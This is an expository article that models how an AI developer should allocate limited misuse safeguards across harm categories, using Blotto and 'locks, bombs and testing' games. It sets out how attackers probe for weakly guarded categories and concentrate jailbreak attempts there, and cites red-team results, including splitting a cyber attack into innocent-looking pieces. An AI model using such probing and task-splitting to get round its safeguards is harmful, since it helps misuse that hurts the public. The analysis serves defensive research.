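# Dividing limited safeguards among harm categories when attackers can probe first: Colonel Blotto games with reconnaissance

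## Background: Blotto games and the safeguards on a language model

The developer of a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers requests in ordinary language, has to stop people from using it to do harm. Suppose the developer is worried about five harm categories, or kinds of misuse it tries to prevent: help with biological weapons, chemical weapons, breaking into computers, fraud and stalking. Suppose also that it has enough staff, money and computing power to guard only two of them well, while the other three get ordinary protection that a determined person can get round. If it makes the natural choice and guards the two that would do the most damage, people who want to misuse the model can still ask a few test questions in each category, find where the protection is poor, and concentrate their effort there. The developer has to take this probing into account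 when it chooses which two to guard.

Mathematicians and economists have worked for a century on problems like this, called Colonel Blotto games. The versions in which an attacker tests the targets before striking are much newer. The papers on those versions are about Afghan insurgents and abstract boxes with locks, so any claim that applies these games to language models needs separate support.

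### Two budgets, several battlefields

The French mathematician Émile Borel set out the first Blotto game in 1921. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) explains the standard form for engineers. Two players each divide a fixed budget of forces over several battlefields at the same time, without seeing what the other does. Each battlefield has a value, and the side that sends more forces there takes all of it. Forces on a lost battlefield earn nothing, and forces beyond the number needed to win earn nothing extra, so each side wants to win narrowly and to send as few forces as possible to the battlefields it loses.

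The name "Colonel Blotto" came later, from a puzzle book. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, traced it to a puzzle by H. Phillips, who wrote as "Caliban". In the puzzle, Colonel Blotto has four units with which to occupy four mountain fortresses, and does not know how three enemy units are spread among the fortresses. Grometstein and Shoham date the book to 1933, whereas Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, gives 1924. Paarporn and Marden credit the name to Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, but by 1949 the statistician John Tukey was already writing about the colonel as somebody his readers knew.

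Suppose two players each have 12 units to divide among three battlefields of equal value. An even split, 4-4-4, loses to 6-6-0, which takes two of the three battlefields. But 6-6-0 loses to 0-7-5, and 0-7-5 loses to 6-0-6. With equal budgets, any fixed division loses to an opponent who can guess it. The opponent leaves empty the battlefield where the player has sent the most units, and uses the units saved to narrowly outnumber the player on the other two.

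A commander can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among allocations at random with set probabilities. Gross and Wagner found good mixed strategies for this case, with forces that can be split into fractions. Under their plan, the force on each hill (their battlefields are hills) is equally likely to be any amount from zero to two-thirds of the total, and the three amounts add up to the whole. To choose an allocation, the commander draws an equilateral triangle, places a hemisphere over the circle that fits inside it, picks a random point on the hemisphere and projects it straight down onto the triangle. The distances from where the point lands to the three sides give the shares.

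With 12 units, Blotto's force on each hill under this plan is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. An opponent who sends 4 units to a hill outnumbers Blotto there with probability 4/8, and one who sends 6 does so with probability 6/8. Any units beyond 8 are wasted. However an opponent divides his own 12 units among the three hills, he therefore wins at most 12/8, or one and a half, hills on average. He can hold Blotto to the same average by playing the same way.

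When both sides do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium, and they call its expected payoff the value of the game, which here is one and a half hills each. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that every equilibrium has the same value in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy does at least that well on average against any opponent. For a defender, the value is therefore a ceiling on expected damage, though the damage in a single play can be higher.

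Gross and Wagner also solved the game with two battlefields and unequal budgets, a result that Paarporn and Marden say remained the state of the art for over fifty years. In 2006 the economist Brian Roberson solved the case of unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable battlefields. Much recent work uses the General Lotto game, a variant in which each side only has to keep to its budget on average, because the algebra is far easier.

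### When one side defends and moves first

Blotto and his enemy want the same hills and have the same kind of forces, but a developer and the people who want to misuse its model differ in both aims and means. The developer can only avoid a loss in each category, and safeguards are different in kind from attacks. Attack-defence games, a branch of the Blotto family, give the two sides such unequal roles.

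The order of moves usually changes as well. Powell (2007) points out in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* that a defender often has to commit its resources before an attacker decides where to strike. *A Review of Attacker–Defender Games and Cyber Security* (2024) finds the same order in most two-stage models. A developer also has to put its safeguards in place before the public can use the model.

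How much damage this causes depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose the five categories are equally harmful, with a value of 1 each, and the developer can guard only two of them well. The attacker can make one serious attack, which always succeeds in a poorly guarded category and never in a well guarded one. If the developer always guards the same two and the attacker knows which, the attack succeeds and the damage is 1. If the developer instead picks its two at random from the ten possible pairs, each category has a two-in-five chance of being well guarded. An attacker who knows these odds but can't see which pair was picked then has a three-in-five chance of success in any category, so expected damage falls to 0.6. No other plan can lower it further, because an attacker who chooses a category uniformly at random has a three-in-five chance of hitting a poorly guarded one, whichever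 two the developer guards.

If the attacker has a perfect view of the safeguards, the damage returns to 1, because he knows which three categories are open. According to the review, this assumption appears in most of the attack-defence literature. Under it, a defender gains nothing by randomising and must decide which targets most deserve protection. Some may deserve none, according to the review's account of Vicki Bier's work on defending many targets against an attacker with unknown preferences.

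Most of this work also needs an assumption about how the targets relate to each other. The baseline case in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) assumes that the sites are independent, so what the defender spends on one has no effect on any other. Powell then considers cases where the defender can also pay for something that protects all the sites at once, such as border defence. The testing games described next assume independent sites.

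### Reconnaissance: from insurgents to locks and bombs

In practice, attackers usually have a partial view of the defenses. They look around first and sometimes get it wrong. Sonin and Wright (2024), in *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics*, built this imperfect reconnaissance into a Blotto game to explain how insurgents choose their targets.

In their model, a government can defend only some of its facilities. An attack on a defended facility fails, and an attack on an undefended one succeeds with a set probability. Once the defences are in place, the rebels receive a report on each facility, "defended" or "vulnerable", which is correct with a probability between one half and one. At one half, the reports are worthless and the game is an ordinary Blotto game. The government does best to choose which facilities to defend at random, with all combinations equally likely,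 because the rebels would attack whatever a fixed choice left undefended. The rebels follow their reports, and they concentrate their attacks more heavily on a few facilities as the reports become more accurate.

Sonin and Wright then looked for this pattern in declassified US military records of hundreds of thousands of combat operations in Afghanistan. They used the suitability of local land for growing opium as a measure of how much money rebels could raise. More money was associated with more attacks and more complex ones, and the link was strongest where insurgents had run surveillance early in the campaign, which the records show for 70 of the country's 398 districts. The records include only detected surveillance, so insurgents may also have scouted some of the other 328. Still, this is evidence from a real conflict that scouting changes where attackers go, which most Blotto games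 lack. It is unclear how far it applies to people attacking a language model.

Konstantin Sonin of the University of Chicago is one of that study's two authors. *Bayesian Game of Locks, Bombs and Testing*, by the mathematician Isaac Sonin (2019), takes its idea from an earlier version of the study and removes the wartime setting. His game, called the testing game here, works as follows.

1. A defender has n boxes and k locks, with k smaller than n, and puts the locks into boxes of its choice. A lock protects its box completely.
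2. An attacker tests every box. The test reports "lock" or "no lock" and can err either way. Its sensitivity, a, is the chance that it correctly reports a lock where there is one. Its specificity, b, is the chance that it correctly reports an open box as open.
3. The attacker distributes m bombs among the boxes, several to a box if that seems best. Each bomb in an open box explodes with probability p, independently of the rest, and one explosion destroys the box.
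4. The attacker gains the total value of the destroyed boxes, and the defender loses the same amount.

Both players know all of these numbers, but only the attacker sees the test results. The defender can still work out how a sensible attacker would respond to each possible set of results and choose the odds for placing its locks accordingly. In a later paper, *Symmetric Case of Locks, Bombs and Testing Model*, Sonin (2023) solves the game for identical boxes, identifies the testing stage as the feature earlier Blotto games lacked, and credits the insurgency study with the inspiration and some of the basic ideas.

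The attackers in the two games have different aims. Sonin and Wright's rebels try to maximise the chance of at least one success, so a second success is worth nothing to them. The bomber in the testing game tries to maximise total damage, so a second destroyed box is worth as much as the first if the boxes have equal value. The bomber's aim fits better for a developer that cares about total harm across all categories, but it fits less well if a single disaster would far outweigh all other harm.

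In his 2019 paper, Isaac Sonin calls sites, locks and bombs "rather abstract terms" and suggests other readings. For example, election campaigns spread their efforts over battleground states, with polls as the tests, and doctors spread a limited dose of treatment over a patient's organs. Language models are another reading, though Sonin did not propose it.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

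A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse in a category harder. Two kinds provide much of the protection. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests and rewards refusals until the model declines such requests by itself. The second is the classifier, a separate program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the model's answer as it appears. Either can stop the exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a third classifier design from the AI company Anthropic, the exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. They adopted it because some harmful answers look harmless without the request.

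A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards on many requests, or even in many categories. Cunningham and colleagues define the term more narrowly. They call a method universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the test questions in one domain, so a jailbreak that is universal in their sense can work in only one category.

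Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means authorising people or programs to attack a model and find its weaknesses before others do. Anthropic's red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' final classifier system. They looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. Anthropic built these classifiers for that group of weapons and not for fraud or stalking, so in the testing game they correspond to a lock on some boxes.

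Red-teaming used to produce mostly descriptions of what went wrong, but it now produces numbers, above all the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, another model, or a simple program that searches the answer for certain words. Definitions of success also vary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the monitoring system fails to flag it and a second model rates the answer as harmful, given the original request. (The "probes" in the title are detectors that read a model's internal activity, not attempts by attackers to test its defenses.) A looser definition would count every attack the monitor failed to flag, including those in which rewording had made the request harmless.

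These differences make it risky to carry a success rate from one study to another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare this common practice to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new drug against three-year survival under the old one. One study may score the best of many responses to each request while another scores a single try, and the first will report a higher rate for the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues also note that most jailbreak studies treat safety and refusal as the same thing, which other researchers increasingly question. These problems matter for the testing game because p is the chance that one attack on an open box succeeds. A published rate can't be used as p if it reflects the best of many tries or was measured against well guarded requests.

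### Reading the testing game as a model of misuse

A probe is a low-effort test that an attacker uses to learn whether a category is well protected. An attempt is a serious attack on one category, made after probing. The middle column of the table shows how Isaac Sonin's game applies to a language model, and the right-hand column lists what must be true for each match to be exact.

| In the testing game | For a language model | What the match assumes |
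|---|---|---|
| Box, n in all | Harm category, such as fraud | Categories have clear borders, and protection in one gives none to another |
| Value of a box (c in Sonin's papers) | Harm value, h: the damage if an attack on the category succeeds | One number captures the damage, both sides use the same number, and damages add up across categories |
| Lock, k in all | Safeguard that guards a category well | All safeguards are alike, a category either has one or does not, and no attempt gets past one |
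| Test | Probe | The attacker probes every category, at no cost and no risk, and an error in one category does not make an error in another more likely |
| Sensitivity a and specificity b | Chance that a probe correctly reports a protected category as protected (a), or an unprotected one as unprotected (b) | Both sides know these rates |
| Bomb, m in all | Attempt | The attacker has a fixed number of attempts and assigns them all before seeing how any of them turns out |
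| Chance of explosion, p | Chance that one attempt on an unprotected category succeeds | The chance is the same for every attempt and every category, and attempts succeed or fail independently |
| Order of play: locks, tests, bombs | The developer sets its safeguards, then attackers probe, then they make their attempts | The safeguards stay as they are between probe and attempt, and the developer does not see what the probes showed |

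An "unprotected" category in the table has only the ordinary protection, which a determined person can get round. The example of the five equal categories uses n = 5, k = 2, m = 1, p = 1 and h = 1 throughout. Its expected damage is 0.6 when probes are no better than a coin toss (a = b = 1/2) and 1 when they never err (a = b = 1).

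## What developers have to divide, and how unevenly models are protected now

In the testing game the defender's budget is k identical locks, but a developer's budget has several parts that don't convert easily into each other. To guard a harm category well, a developer needs examples of the misuse to train on, staff who understand the subject, computing power to run the classifiers, and users who will put up with some refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures for most of these, which suggest that computing power now limits a large developer less than the other resources do.

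### Computing power, false refusals, staff and training data

A classifier that reads every exchange uses computing power on each one. Anthropic calls its design a constitutional classifier because a written set of rules, or "constitution", defines what it should block. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

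Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed for screening by splitting it into two stages. A detector that needs very little computation checks every exchange using the model's internal activity, and a larger classifier checks only the exchanges the detector flags. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for four successive designs.

| Design | Computing overhead (previous generation = 100) | Rate at which red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
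|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation in this table cost the same 23.7% extra as the first version, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. A developer could then afford similar classifiers for many categories. The last column counts all refusals, justified or not, so the final system wrongly refused at most five harmless requests in 10,000. It refused more traffic than the plain two-stage design, but red-teamers found fewer vulnerabilities in it.

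False refusals became a much bigger problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic judged the model capable enough in biology and hacking to give serious attackers real help. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above.

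Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests and accepted the false refusals that resulted. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives three reasons: misuse could be catastrophic, harmful and beneficial research often look alike, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. By early August, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model had fallen by about 85%.

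Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in computer security. It deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". When researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation that safeguards visible to users are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means more false positives.

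By September, Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards with the successor model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this reduction to a policy change that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. Because the safeguards now restrict fewer uses, the 60% figure overstates how much more accurate the classifier has become.

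Staff time is harder to price. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. A developer can evidently raise k quickly by taking people off other work.

Developers also have to divide outside testers' time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model, states that Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests on the cyber safeguards, and that another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts. Red-teamers spent far longer, 1,700 hours, on Cunningham and colleagues' weapons classifiers, but the two exercises differed too much in method for the hours to measure how well each category is guarded.

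Published figures on training data are the scarcest. Anthropic says it built the data for its cyber classifiers by gathering examples of harmful exchanges, then adding variants that resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most and attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible. So a developer also has to divide its effort within a category, which a game that treats each category as a single battlefield leaves out.

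### Biological weapons first, then computer attacks

Anthropic made its best documented choice between harm categories in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy publicly commits it to stronger protections when models reach set thresholds of dangerous capability. Earlier models had only the baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For Opus 4, the company added ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that monitor both requests and answers.

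Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes new safeguards against misuse that are narrow in scope. They aim to stop extended help with CBRN weapons that goes beyond what people could already do without a language model. They do not aim to address other kinds of misuse, stop non-universal jailbreaks, or withhold single facts that anybody can look up. At first, according to a footnote, the measures covered only biological weapons, because Anthropic believed these made up the vast majority of the risk.

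In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic justified the CBRN threshold by arguing that a model able to help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons could greatly increase the number of people able to do that kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but applied the protections as a precaution, partly to develop and test them before it needed them.

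These reasons all concern the size of the harm, not where attackers would turn if they found biology protected. That omission may matter little if one category's harm value is far above the rest. It matters more when several categories are close in value. In the example with five equal categories, expected damage rose from 0.6 to 1 when the choice of which two to protect was fixed and known to attackers.

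The scope has grown since. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. The company now works with two levels. It judges that Fable 5.1 can meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but can't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic already had classifiers against computer attacks before Fable 5, and it gave them a much larger safety margin for that release than for any earlier one. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in both biology and computer security. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

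Developers put some of their effort into limiting the spread of the technology itself. Fable 5.1 has stronger defences against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) describes another measure, which limited Fable 5's usefulness to people building competing frontier models. Anthropic's announcements describe no comparable special classifiers for fraud or stalking.

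OpenAI made a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracked three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be included, an area had to pose a risk that was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either too sudden or too lasting to remedy afterwards. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which the 2023 version had tracked. The two companies classified cybersecurity differently in 2025, but both chose their priorities by the severity of the harm and how much a model adds to it.

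### A fivefold spread within one small model

These policies show where developers intend to put their effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection each category of harm actually had, but in small open-weight models rather than the commercial ones discussed above.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure how much computing an attack needs. An automated attack gets up to ten tries at each harmful request, and another language model judges every answer. The attack stops as soon as the judge marks an answer unsafe. The researchers then add up the arithmetic operations used by the attack, including the judge's. One pass of text through a model takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model and L is the length of the text in tokens, or word fragments.

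Let R(λ) be the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within λ tries, and C(λ) the average computing used per request up to that point. The computing needed to break the model is the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) is at least one half. This measure distinguishes a model that fails on the first try from one that fails on the tenth, whereas the success rate over ten tries would be 100% for both.

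The study covers ten models, three kinds of attack and two sets of test requests. Its comparison between categories uses only one kind of attack, the one that needs the fewest resources, on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a four-billion-parameter model with extra safety training, and on the same model without that training.

On HarmBench, a set of 200 requests in six categories, the safety-trained model was most expensive to break in harassment and bullying, at about five times the cost of the cheapest category, cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion. On JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests in ten categories, "expert advice" was the most expensive category, at about three times the cost of privacy, the cheapest. The second result only partly supports the first, because the two sets share some requests and ten requests per category is a small sample.

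The extra safety training raised the overall computation this attack required on HarmBench from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. Most of the added protection was against harassment, misinformation and general harm. By a second measure, the attacker's average success per unit of computing, the training made cybercrime and illegal activities easier to exploit. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a third category also got worse, but they identify it as chemical and biological weapons in their text and as misinformation in a figure caption.

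These costs translate into the terms of the testing game if one assumes that every try in a category succeeds with the same chance p, independently of the others, and uses the same amount of computing. Attacks stop at the first success, so the average number of tries per request is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(λ−1) = [1 − (1 − p)^λ] / p.

The numerator is the share of requests that have succeeded, which is one half when the measure stops. The average is therefore 0.5/p, so a fivefold spread in this average means a fivefold spread in p. For example, p could be one half in the weakest category and one tenth in the strongest. Ehghaghi and colleagues do not make this conversion, and it is rough, because some requests in a category are easier than others. But Isaac Sonin's game assumes a single p for every unprotected box, which would be hard to reconcile with a fivefold spread across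 six categories that all had the same kind of safety training.

It would not deter many attackers, though. A single data-centre graphics processor does 24.5 trillion operations in about a second, and attackers who read the answers themselves don't need the judge. They mostly need time and skill, which the measure doesn't include.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that uneven training data caused the spread. They cite *SORRY-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark paper by Xie and colleagues, for the claim that safety training sets cover some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others. But Xie and colleagues counted requests in datasets for testing refusals, not for training them, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not examine the Qwen model's training data. Their explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require training the same model on differently balanced data and comparing the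 categories again.

Other results in the study cast doubt on whether more training reliably increases protection. Tulu 3, a family of open models for which every stage of training is available, was best protected after the first stage following basic training. The low-compute attack succeeded on 50% of HarmBench requests after that stage, 67% after the next and 90% after the last. The extra safety training for the Qwen model also raised the success rate of the most computing-intensive attack from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which were in ordinary language, unlike the text this attack produces.

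None of their attacks adapted to the model's defences, and the automatic judge may be harsher in some categories than in others, which alone would make the results differ. The fivefold difference shows that protection can be very uneven within one model, but it is weak evidence about which categories are least protected in large developers' commercial models.

### Scores by category for a large model

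Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, a current commercial model, gives results by category. Testers sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of answers that did not help with the harm. They also had another model play a user who steers a long conversation towards harm. They ran both tests on the bare model and on the Claude.ai website's version, which adds standing instructions called a system prompt. The results for two of the areas follow.

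| | Single requests, bare model | Single requests, Claude.ai | Long conversations, bare model | Long conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Anthropic warns against concluding from the third column that self-harm is less well protected than child safety, because its graders use different criteria for each area in the long conversations. Comparisons within a row are safer, and they show that the system prompt has a large effect. Over all 16 areas, the prompt raised the share of harmless answers to single requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from zero to 0.34%. The system prompt, which is a few paragraphs of instructions, thus protects every category at once, and no lock in the testing game can do that.

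According to the card, the bare Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5 on single requests, mostly because of its answers about illegal drugs. Anthropic grades those answers strictly, and many that failed discouraged drug use but included practical detail. In long conversations, the model did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

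The weak score for biological weapons measures only the model's ordinary protection, because Anthropic's testers ran these evaluations without the extra safeguards that protect the model in public use. Anthropic guards no area more heavily than this one, and an attacker on the public service would also face the classifiers.

The cyber tests did include the safeguards. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce a working attack by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad ends. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others.

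### Which of these figures fit the game

Gray Swan's result comes closest to measuring an attacker's chance of success against a protected category. If the 100 harmful questions were a random sample, a run with no successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3%. In the testing game, this chance is exactly zero. That may be close enough for a single automated attacker, but a skilled person with more time could succeed more often.

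The harmless-answer rates from the system card can't serve as p because nobody was trying to jailbreak the model in the single-request tests, so the rates don't show how it would respond to a determined user. The compute figures in *Risk Under Pressure* put different categories on one scale, so they could represent relative levels of ordinary protection if somebody measured them for the model in question with several kinds of attack.

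Harm values are harder to come by. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it.

Only the first bears directly on h. The second concerns spillover, the third is closer to p, and the fourth affects how many people make attempts. A developer that used the total score as a harm value would count p twice, once in h and once on its own. The scale also ranks jailbreaks rather than harm categories, and a ranking by severity is not enough because the game has to add damages together.

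The Amazon episode also shows that a developer's loss can be much larger than the harm done. Every model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new ability. Yet the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users for almost three weeks. The testing game assumes that the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, but a developer that fears such a response has reason to devote more of its safeguards to computer security than the harm alone would justify.

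Even n and k depend on how the categories are defined. HarmBench has six categories by Ehghaghi and colleagues' count, JailbreakBench has ten, and Anthropic's single-request tests have 16. If a developer guards two categories at random and the attacker learns nothing from probing, the chance that an attempt lands on an unprotected category is 67% (4/6) with HarmBench's categories and 88% (14/16) with Anthropic's, even though the safeguards are the same.

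None of these tests measures the sensitivity and specificity of probes, a and b. They score the help an attacker ends up with, but don't record how well he could have guessed beforehand, from a few low-effort requests, which categories had the stronger safeguards.

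## What probes tell the attacker and how the attempts are then spent

Without measurements of a and b, a worked example has to assume their values. This one again uses the five equally harmful categories, two of them well guarded (n = 5, k = 2, h = 1). It assumes that a probe is right four times out of five, whether or not the category is protected (a = b = 0.8), and that one attempt on an unprotected category succeeds half the time (p = 0.5). If the assumptions listed earlier hold, Isaac Sonin's formulas for identical boxes give the attacker's best plan exactly.

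### Random placement and imperfect reports

The developer moves first and picks its two categories at random, with all ten pairs equally likely. Sonin considers it intuitively clear that this is best, and a short argument supports him. Suppose the developer uses some other plan but randomly shuffles the category names before applying it. If the attacker knew the shuffle, he would do exactly as well as against the original plan, because the categories are alike, and without knowing it he can do no better. Shuffling any plan this way produces the uniform choice, so no plan beats it.

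This argument doesn't depend on a, b, p or m. A developer whose categories are equally harmful can therefore place its safeguards without knowing how good the probes are, though it needs to know this to predict the damage. When harms differ, the uniform choice is no longer best, and *Attack-Defense Game Model with Testing* (2026) solves that case as a matrix game.

The attacker then probes each category once. He can go wrong in two ways:

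- Fraud has a strong safeguard, but his test question is so mild that the model answers it, and he concludes that fraud is unprotected. The chance of this error is 1 − a, or 0.2.
- Stalking has only ordinary protection, but the model refuses his test question because of one alarming word, and he concludes that stalking is protected. The chance of this error is 1 − b, also 0.2.

Suppose that three probes report "unprotected" and two report "protected". The counts are correct, since exactly two categories have safeguards, but the reports may still point to the wrong categories. The attacker uses Bayes' rule to judge how far to trust them. For every possible placement of the two safeguards, he calculates how likely it was to produce these five reports and weights the placements accordingly.

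| Safeguards hidden among the three "unprotected" reports | Number of placements | Chance of these reports under each placement | Probability after probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8⁵ = 0.32768 | 0.721 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00128 | 0.008 |

The expected number of safeguards among the three apparently unprotected categories is therefore 0.270 + 2 × 0.008, or about 0.29. Each of these categories has a chance of just under 0.10 of being protected, and so about a 0.90 chance of being unprotected. The two apparently protected categories hold the remaining 1.71 safeguards on average, so each has a 0.14 chance of being unprotected. Before probing, each of the five categories had a 0.60 chance of being unprotected.

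The calculation is short because the categories are alike. In the general game, the attacker needs a separate plan for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of reports, which is 65,536 for the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's tests. In the symmetrical game, how he treats a category depends only on its own report and the total number of categories reported as unprotected, which Sonin calls x. He therefore needs only 17 plans, one for each possible value of x.

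### Why each report bears on every category

The attacker knows that there are exactly two safeguards, so he also learns something about stalking from a report about fraud. Sonin illustrates this with three boxes and one lock. If very accurate tests find no lock in the first two boxes, the attacker can infer that it is in the third without testing it.

In the five-category example, the same report can mean quite different things depending on the other four.

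| "Unprotected" reports (x) | How often this happens | Chance that an apparently unprotected category is unprotected | Chance that an apparently protected category is unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | – | 0.60 |
| 1 | 6.4% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 27.7% | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 45.4% | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 17.9% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.60 | – |

If only one category appears unprotected, it almost certainly is. The other four can't all have safeguards, so each is slightly more likely than not to be unprotected, even though it appears protected. If four categories appear unprotected, at least one of those reports must be wrong, so the attacker should trust each of them less. If all five reports agree, they don't distinguish between the categories, and the probability that any given category is unprotected returns to 0.60.

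Liu (2019), in *Optimal Strategies in "Locks, Bombs and Testing" (LBT) Problem*, a doctoral thesis that Isaac Sonin supervised, solved a version without this link. In Liu's version, each box gets a lock with probability λ, independently of the rest, so the total number of locks varies. Bayes' rule then applies to one category at a time:

- chance of being unprotected after an "unprotected" report: (1 − λ)b / [(1 − λ)b + λ(1 − a)]
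- chance of being unprotected after a "protected" report: (1 − λ)(1 − b) / [(1 − λ)(1 − b) + λa].

Setting λ = 2/5 keeps the average protection the same as before. The chance that a category is unprotected is then 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, after an "unprotected" report and 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, after a "protected" one, whatever the other probes report. When the number of safeguards was fixed, three "unprotected" reports gave 0.90 and 0.14, so knowing the total made the attacker more certain in both cases. But with four "unprotected" reports, knowing the total lowers his confidence in each of them from 0.86 to 0.73.

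The fixed version suits language models if attackers know how many categories have special safeguards. The independent version fits better if separate teams decide about each category without a common budget. For one attempt, expected damage averaged over all possible reports is 0.440 in the fixed version and 0.424 in the independent one. A developer could therefore reduce expected damage slightly by letting the number of safeguards vary at random around two. But it would need three or more almost a third of the time, which isn't possible with a fixed budget.

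Liu's own numbers imply a far larger gain, but one of them can't be right. With eight boxes, half of them locked on average, and 50 bombs, the thesis gives an expected damage of 3.99 boxes in the fixed version and 3.27 in the independent one. Four boxes are open on average in both versions, and the best plan with 50 bombs puts at least five in every box. At Liu's p of 0.6, five bombs destroy an open box 99% of the time, so the expected damage in the independent version must be at least 3.96, not 3.27.

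### When one number describes the quality of a probe

With a fixed number of safeguards, the attacker's conclusions from a given set of reports depend on a and b only through one number,

Q = ab / [(1 − a)(1 − b)].

Sonin called this property "counterintuitive" when he announced it in 2019. The table of placements shows that it arises because each extra safeguard in a category reported as "unprotected" makes the reports 16 times less likely, where 16 is the value of Q when a = b = 0.8.

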